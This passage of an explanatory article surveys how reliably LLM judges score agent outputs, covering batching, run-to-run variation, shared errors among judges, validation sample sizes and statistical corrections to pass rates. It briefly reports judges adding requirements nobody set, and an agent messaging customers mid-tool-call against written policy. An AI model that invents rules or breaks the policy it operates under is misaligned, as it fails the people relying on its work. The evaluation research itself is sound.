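| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference only | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Source only | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Both | 61.8% | About 90% |

Two good summaries of an article can select different facts. The judge often flagged a true sentence because the reference summary had left it out, even when the judge could have found the same fact in the article. This problem doesn't arise when a question has only one correct answer.

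Most fields in a structured output have one correct value, so a ground truth should help there as well. A free-text field such as a dataset's known biases is more like a summary, because the ground truth may list only some of the biases the source describes. Judging such a field against the source alone may be fairer. Kumar and colleagues did not test field-by-field comparison, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they recorded before running their experiments met the standard they had set.

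When a judge scores dictionaries, the context it lacks is more often a rule than a document. Kumar and colleagues point out that if two situations require different verdicts but look identical to the judge, it must get one of them wrong. The shop's null in `returns` is an example. Even a more capable judge can't work out what the null means, but one line in the prompt can explain it. Field definitions, units and the period an average covers belong in the prompt for the same reason.

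Irrelevant material can make a judge report more errors that don't exist. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a document from a different question, its false error reports rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found almost as many errors as it did with the full source.

### Many criteria in one call

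Judging every field in a separate call is slow and expensive, so teams often put many criteria in one prompt. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this lowers accuracy. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human-labelled cases. In each, a judge decides whether an agent's work meets one requirement, such as a citation format. The work is either a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or a coding agent's log, averaging about 49,000.

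With one requirement per call, the best judges had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on logs. Peng and colleagues then tested six models with several requirements per call. Accuracy on reports changed little and sometimes improved. On logs, every model was less accurate once a call contained four or five requirements, often by 10 points or more. The team attributes the difference to the length of the logs, because the evidence is spread out and the judge has to search the log again for each requirement.

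They also tried two changes to the prompt. A flexible version accepted equivalent wording, while a strict version demanded that the work meet the requirement explicitly and completely. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, from the standard prompt:

| Judge | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Logs, flexible | Logs, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | -4.0 | -2.5 | -9.2 |
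| DeepSeek V4 Flash | -1.3 | -2.5 | -8.1 | -1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | -2.9 | -4.1 | -4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | -0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | -2.5 | -2.6 | -5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | -0.7 | +0.4 | -5.2 | +11.8 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The table supports this only in part, because Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six on logs, lost 9.2 points with the strict prompt. These tests used a fifth of the benchmark, with only about 170 cases based on logs, so some of the differences may be noise. It is safer to conclude that a prompt that improves one judge can make another worse, so a team should retest its prompt whenever it changes the judge.

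The team read the judges' explanations and found two common mistakes. Judges treated partial evidence as full compliance and added requirements that nobody had set. With structured outputs, a judge might accept a list with only two of the three correct items, or reject a revenue figure for lacking a currency sign that the rules don't require.

Batching should cause less trouble with a small dictionary than with a coding log, because the two values the judge compares are short and easy to find. A table with hundreds of cells may be more like the log. RuVerBench contains neither small dictionaries nor large tables, but a team can measure the effect of batching on its own data by judging the same outputs twice, once with one field per call and once with all fields together. One record per call is a reasonable compromise.

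### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge may return different verdicts on the same input. Feng and colleagues ran a yes-or-no judge twice on 998 short answers, and about 2% of the verdicts changed (an average score difference of 0.018). Verdicts on whole tables appear to be less stable, since single votes in Yoon and colleagues' training runs differed from the majority far more often for tables than for text answers.

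Repeated votes reduce this variation. On RuVerBench, most of the improvement came from the first three to five votes, and the improvement was larger for coding logs than for reports.

The choice of labels also affects how reliable a judge is. Feng and colleagues found that verdicts such as "cannot judge" and "partly correct" were the least repeatable. Between 79% and 89% of the answers that judges declined to grade were correct, so leaving them out of the score would penalise the agent. A short list of clearly defined labels leaves less room for a judge's verdicts to vary.

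Some apparent instability is only a formatting failure. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a judge's free-text replies sometimes ended before the verdict, and recommended requiring replies to follow a fixed schema. In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable because the judges' own JSON had missing or mismatched fields.

More votes can't correct an error that a judge makes every time, and such errors can reverse which option scores better in a comparison. Feng and colleagues showed this with rules for estimating how confident a model should be in its answers. They scored each rule by the squared difference between the confidence it estimated and the label (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better.

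Suppose a model gives a right answer, and one rule assigns it a confidence of 1.00 and another 0.72. With the correct label, their scores are 0 and 0.08, and the first rule wins. If the scorer wrongly rejects the answer, the scores become 1 and 0.52, and the second rule wins. In general, a grading error $e$ on one answer shifts the difference between the scores of rules $a$ and $b$ by

$$-2\,(p_a - p_b)\,e$$

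where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the two confidences, and $e$ is -1 for a false fail and +1 for a false pass. If the false fails mostly affect answers on which the same rule is less confident, the shifts add up instead of cancelling.

In the team's pilot study, scoring errors reversed the result of a comparison. Exact string matching rejected 48 of 115 right answers, and by its labels the adjusted rules beat the model's own stated confidence by 0.239. By human labels on the same 141 answers, the adjusted rules were worse by 0.103. They were also worse by human labels on new questions, but only by 0.017, which could be due to chance. The scorer that caused the reversal was a simple rule, not a language model. The judges that the team tested chose the right rule on the pooled pilot answers, though not always within smaller groups.

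A judge's errors can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A gets 80 of 100 fields right and agent B gets 75, but A writes company names in an unusual form that the judge often rejects. If the judge wrongly fails 12 of A's correct fields and 3 of B's, and passes no incorrect ones, A scores 68 and B scores 72. Running the judge five times would only repeat the wrong order. Any consistent error that affects one agent's outputs more than another's will distort the comparison, whether or not the answers are short.

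### Errors that judges share

Using several different judges works well only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found that nine leading models provide about as much information as two independent votes. The models came from seven families. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

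The effective number of votes from $k$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, $\bar{\rho}$ is 0 and all nine votes count. If the judges always err together, it is 1 and they amount to a single vote. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

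All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another dataset, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree on, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators rejected. This is less likely when a field has a clear ground truth.

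Newer models are more accurate but don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three amounted to 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker models to a larger group of leading ones made the errors more varied. But the majority vote of the eleven judges in this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

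RuVerBench gives a more hopeful result for checks against specific requirements. Among three leading judges, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on logs. If overlap means the errors both judges made as a share of those either made, 16.1% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, and three such judges would be worth about two independent ones. Comparing fields is more like checking requirements than choosing the better of two replies, but none of these studies measured it.

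Judges that compare dictionaries will still share any error that comes from the prompt or the ground truth. If the instructions allow a difference of "1%" in a value that is itself a percentage, several judges may choose the same wrong reading, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A rule-based scorer is a more useful check in that case, because whoever writes the code has to choose between one percentage point and 1% of the value, and can notice that the instructions allow both.

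## How should a judge be validated and its scores corrected?

To validate a judge, people usually score a sample of outputs themselves and compare their verdicts with the judge's. The number and kinds of cases in the sample determine what this comparison shows.

### What "no errors" means

Wu and colleagues drew a random sample of 163 answers to their questions about cyberattacks, reviewed GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If a judge errs at a rate $e$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

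$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases, all judged correctly | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 76 | 3.9% |
| 132 | 2.2% |
| 163 | 1.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Even if a judge made no errors on 40 cases, the number used to check the glucose judge, its true error rate could therefore be as high as about 7%.

The cyberattack sample also tests the judge on only 132 of its 163 cases, because the agent never submitted an answer in the other 31. Of the 132 answers, 76 were wrong and 56 were right. Only a wrong answer can produce a false pass, so the limit for false passes is 3.9%. The limit for false fails, which can come only from the 56 right answers, is 5.2%.

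Wu and colleagues caution that the judge did so well partly because each answer was a single string. Their human reviewers also followed the same lenient rule as the judge, accepting an answer that named two IP addresses if one was right. A perfect result on such answers is weak evidence that the judge can reliably score dictionaries with many fields.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but fields from the same dictionary are not. A judge that misreads a tolerance may repeat the mistake in every field, so 40 dictionaries with six fields each provide less information than 240 independent cases.

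### A test for every rule

Suppose 2% of fields depend on the difference between null and zero. A random sample of 40 fields has a 45% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 163 contains about three on average. If the judge gets all three right, its error rate on such fields could still be as high as 63%. To bring that upper bound below 10%, the judge must get 29 such fields right without an error, and finding 29 by random sampling would mean labelling about 1,450 fields. Values close to the tolerance limit pose a similar problem if they are equally rare.

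It is much quicker to write the cases on purpose. A good test set covers every rule in the prompt, with pairs of cases that differ only in the detail the rule depends on. For Cui and colleagues' glucose prompt, with the tolerance taken as 1% of the true value, it could start like this:

| Rule | Should match | Should not match |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "avg bg" for mean glucose | Average over all days for average over days with enough wear time |
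| Tolerance | 121.1 for 120.0 | 121.3 for 120.0 |
| Tolerance on a percentage | 50.4% for 50.0% | 50.6% for 50.0% |
| Missing field | Absent for -1 | Absent for 3 |
| Zero and "no data" | Wear time of 0 for -1 | Event count of 0 for -1 |
| Required fields | Only an unlisted field is wrong | A listed field is wrong |
| Records | The same days in another order | One day repeated and another left out |

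Each pair needs several versions with different fields. Some cases should combine two rules, such as a renamed field whose value is just outside the tolerance. Code can supply many of the verdicts, so people only need to label names and free text. If two people can't agree on a verdict, the prompt probably lacks a rule.

The team should set aside part of the test set while it edits the prompt. Otherwise the prompt may work only on the cases the team used to edit it.

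A test set like this contains far more difficult cases than real data, so a team needs to weight the error rate for each kind of case by how common that kind is there to get the overall error rate. Suppose a judge errs on 0.5% of ordinary fields, 20% of values near the limit and 30% of null-against-zero cases, and these make up 95%, 3% and 2% of real data. The overall error rate is 0.475% + 0.6% + 0.6%, or about 1.7%. Most of the errors come from the last two kinds, which make up only 5% of the fields, so the team knows what to fix.

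### Planted errors in spreadsheets

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested a judge criterion by criterion in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch and scores the spreadsheets on 129 criteria, such as having no hard-coded numbers in formulas. Code checks 20 of the criteria, including whether the final figures are right, and a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol checks the other 109.

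For each of these 109 criteria, the team adapted a correct spreadsheet into two examples. One clearly met the criterion. In the other, the author of the task planted a violation that was unambiguous but not obvious. The judge graded all 218 examples three times, which gave 654 verdicts, and 98.2% of them were correct. It missed 11 of 327 violations (3.4%) and wrongly flagged a clean example once. (The paper counts this false fail as a "false positive".)

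Most of the judge's mistakes did not repeat across runs. It was right all three times on 207 examples and at least twice on 217, so a majority vote would have been wrong on only one example. But each criterion had only one violation, so the repeated runs don't show how the judge would handle a different violation of the same criterion.

The team then had experts grade 12 spreadsheets that agents had actually produced. Across 1,152 verdicts, the judge was right 96.4% of the time, but it missed 11.1% of the violations (about 25 of 220, inferred from the percentages), three times the rate for planted errors. Real violations were evidently harder to spot, so a team needs planted errors to test whether the judge can apply each rule at all and real outputs to measure how often it fails in practice.

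The judge wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria that the agents' spreadsheets met. At that rate, a perfect spreadsheet graded on all 109 criteria would get two false flags on average and have only a 13.5% chance of getting none. Poeltl and colleagues therefore allow up to eight violations, with separate limits for four levels of importance, although the final figures must be right. This raises a perfect spreadsheet's chance of passing to 94.6%, but it also lets some faulty spreadsheets through, so they treat their pass rates as upper limits. A scorer that passes a dictionary only if every field is right is likewise more likely to fail a correct dictionary when it has many fields.

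### Revising the tasks until the scores agree

Wong and colleagues used human grades both to test the automatic scorer for their *WideSearch* benchmark and to repair the benchmark itself. Before accepting a task, they had a commercial agent attempt it, and both human experts and the scorer graded the result. If agreement between the human and automatic grades was below 95%, the team flagged the task and its ground truth for revision, then repeated the check.

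This is a good way to find vague questions and mistakes in the ground truth, but it makes the scorer's reported agreement with people harder to interpret. The team measured agreement of 97.8% to 98.3%, depending on the judge model, on 200 answers, one for each task in the final benchmark. All of those tasks had already passed the 95% check, so any task on which the scorer and the experts kept disagreeing would have been missing from the sample.

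The figure is still useful to anyone running *WideSearch*, because it describes the tasks they will use. But it probably overstates how well the same scorer would do on new tables. To estimate that, a team would have to measure agreement on new tasks before revising any of them.

The correct tables average about 1,470 cells, so a 2% disagreement is about 29 cells in a table of that size. A single wrong verdict can change whether a table counts as perfect.

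### Scoring the same outputs again

Rescoring saved outputs with different judges shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge, without needing human labels. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo et al., 2027) tested 124 agent set-ups on 420 office tasks in Chinese, such as turning off an email auto-reply. An agent passes a task if a judge finds that its work supports the expected answer and a separate check confirms that the database is in the right state. Three judges each scored all 52,080 results three times, and the nine average pass rates were all between 66.97% and 67.26%.

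Judges with averages this close can still disagree on many individual results. The gap of 0.29 points means at least 150 verdicts changed, but the number could be much larger. Two judges would have identical averages even if each passed 1,000 results that the other failed. Liu and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed. The database check also keeps the scores close, because a result that fails it can't pass, whatever the judge decides about the answer.

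People reviewed 150 results from one of the strongest agents and agreed with the main judge on 148. That is compatible with a judge error rate from about 0.2% to 4.7%, and the rate could differ for weaker agents.

Rerunning the agents changed the scores more than rejudging their outputs did. Over three runs, the average score for the best of four models fell from 74.4% to 72.0%. A team comparing two agents should therefore repeat the agents' runs as well as the judge's.

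### Correcting a pass rate

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the pass rate. Let $p$ be the true share of right outputs, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The judge passes a share $Se$ of the right outputs and a share $1 - Sp$ of the wrong ones, so the observed pass rate $q$ is

$$q = p\,Se + (1 - p)(1 - Sp)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

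This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Serrao and colleagues' comparison of scorers at Merkle, where 92 of the 150 outputs were right (61.3%), provides an example.

| | Judge alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs passed | 115 (76.7%) | 79 (52.7%) |
| Sensitivity | 98.9% | 81.5% |
| Specificity | 58.6% | 93.1% |
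| Corrected pass rate | 61.3% | 61.3% |

For the judge, the calculation is (0.767 + 0.586 - 1) / (0.989 + 0.586 - 1) = 0.353/0.575 = 0.613. The judge overstates the agent's accuracy by 15 points and the hybrid understates it by 9, yet both corrected rates equal the true one. This match only confirms the algebra, because the error rates come from the same 150 outputs. The correction is useful for outputs that nobody has labelled.

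Suppose the agent answers 1,000 new questions and the judge passes 80% of the answers. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.586 - 1)/0.575, or 67%. This estimate is less certain than the 1,000 answers suggest, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. An approximate standard error is

$$\frac{1}{Se + Sp - 1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0}}$$

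where $n$ is the number of new outputs, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong outputs in the labelled set. With $n$ = 1,000, $n_1$ = 92 and $n_0$ = 58, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 76%. More than two-thirds of the variance comes from the specificity, which rests on only 58 wrong outputs. Labelling more wrong outputs would therefore help more than judging another thousand new ones.

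If experts instead labelled a random 150 of the new outputs, the margin would be about 7.5 points rather than 9, and the team wouldn't need the judge. The advantage of the correction is that the team can reuse its old labels instead of collecting new ones.

The formula fails if the judge can barely tell right from wrong, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the result. It can also give impossible answers. If Merkle's judge passed 35% of a new batch, the corrected rate would be -11%. With a specificity of 58.6%, the judge should pass 41% of outputs even if all of them are wrong, so a much lower pass rate in a large batch would show that its error rates had changed.

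*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) credits Lee and colleagues (2026) with deriving confidence intervals for this correction when the error rates are those of a judge. (A different Lee tested judges with false references.) The intervals are valid only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new outputs as on the labelled ones.

### When the agent changes

That condition can fail as soon as a team releases a new version of its agent. Suppose Merkle improves its agent from 61.3% to 70% correct, but the remaining mistakes are harder to see, so the judge accepts 50% of wrong outputs instead of 41%. The judge now passes 84.2% of all outputs. Correcting that pass rate with the old error rates gives 74.5%, which is 4.5 points too high.

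In this example, the correction makes the comparison less accurate. The true improvement is 8.7 points, while the uncorrected scores show 7.6 and the corrected scores show 13.2. The judge's general leniency makes the gap between the two versions look smaller, and its extra leniency towards the new version makes the gap look larger. These two effects nearly cancel in the uncorrected scores, but the correction removes the effect of the general leniency and magnifies the effect of the extra leniency.

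Li measured how often this happens with coding agents, using 250 tasks in which an agent had to fix a reported problem in real software. The project's own tests decided whether each fix worked. Li took the fixes from 35 publicly released agents, chose 20 pairs of older and newer versions in advance, and had three judges assess each fix without seeing the tests.

| Judge | Median false pass rate | Range across agents | Average error in comparing versions | Same, after correction with the old version's error rates |
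|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Some of this increase would occur even if the judges' error rates were stable, because the correction also magnifies sampling noise. But when Li simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, the average error rose only 1.7-fold, compared with 5.2-fold for the real judges.

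The judges were more lenient towards better agents. On the same tasks, their acceptance rate for failed fixes was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The same pattern appeared with eight agents built on different software. The tests are imperfect. In a sample of failed fixes that most of the judges had accepted, a separate model that saw the official solution disputed 23% of the test failures. These disputes were no more common for stronger agents, so they probably don't explain the pattern.

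The correction should multiply errors less when a judge has a ground truth. In Li's version pairs, the denominator $Se + Sp - 1$ had a median of 0.19 to 0.38, depending on the judge, so the correction multiplied errors by roughly three to five. The denominator is 0.58 for Merkle's judge and 0.75 for its hybrid, which would multiply errors by 1.7 and 1.3. Li did not test structured outputs.

Even so, a change in an agent's habits could affect how accurately a judge scores dictionaries. In another part of Li's study, GPT-6 Sol judged customer-service agents on retail tasks and scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the agents were scored by the final state of the database, GPT-4o was 9.0 points behind. Claude often wrote to the customer while calling a tool, which the written policy forbids but the database check ignores. Nearly a third of the judge's reasons for rejecting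 Claude's successful conversations cited that rule. A judge's error rates could change in the same way if a new version of a data agent renamed its columns or wrote null for a true zero.

Li's advice is to label some outputs from both versions on the same randomly chosen tasks. The judge can still help, through a method called prediction-powered inference:

$$\hat{D} = \bar{H}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar{Z}_{\text{all}} - \bar{Z}_{\text{labelled}})$$

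$\bar{H}$ is the average difference between the versions according to the true labels, $\bar{Z}$ is the average difference according to the judge's verdicts, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the judge. Because the labelled tasks are a random sample, the part in brackets is zero on average. So if the weight is fixed in advance, the judge's errors can't bias the result, even if those errors differ between versions.

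With 80 labelled tasks, the 95% interval was 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with the best weight on the judge. Full weight ($\lambda = 1$) widened it to 19.8. The judge helps so little because most tasks have the same outcome for both versions, and only the rest carry information about the difference.

A more accurate judge would save more labelling. Li considers two versions that differ by 5 points overall and have different outcomes on 25% of 300 tasks. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 217 labelled tasks without a judge. With a judge, it takes 202 if the correlation between the judged and true differences is 0.46, the median in one of Li's datasets. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the number to about 145.

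Old labelled outputs are still useful for detecting changes in the judge, such as when a provider replaces a model but keeps its name. When Li had the three judges rescore 100 old fixes, each judge gave the same verdict as before on between 86 and 91 of them. But rescoring old outputs can't detect errors the judge makes only on a new agent's outputs.
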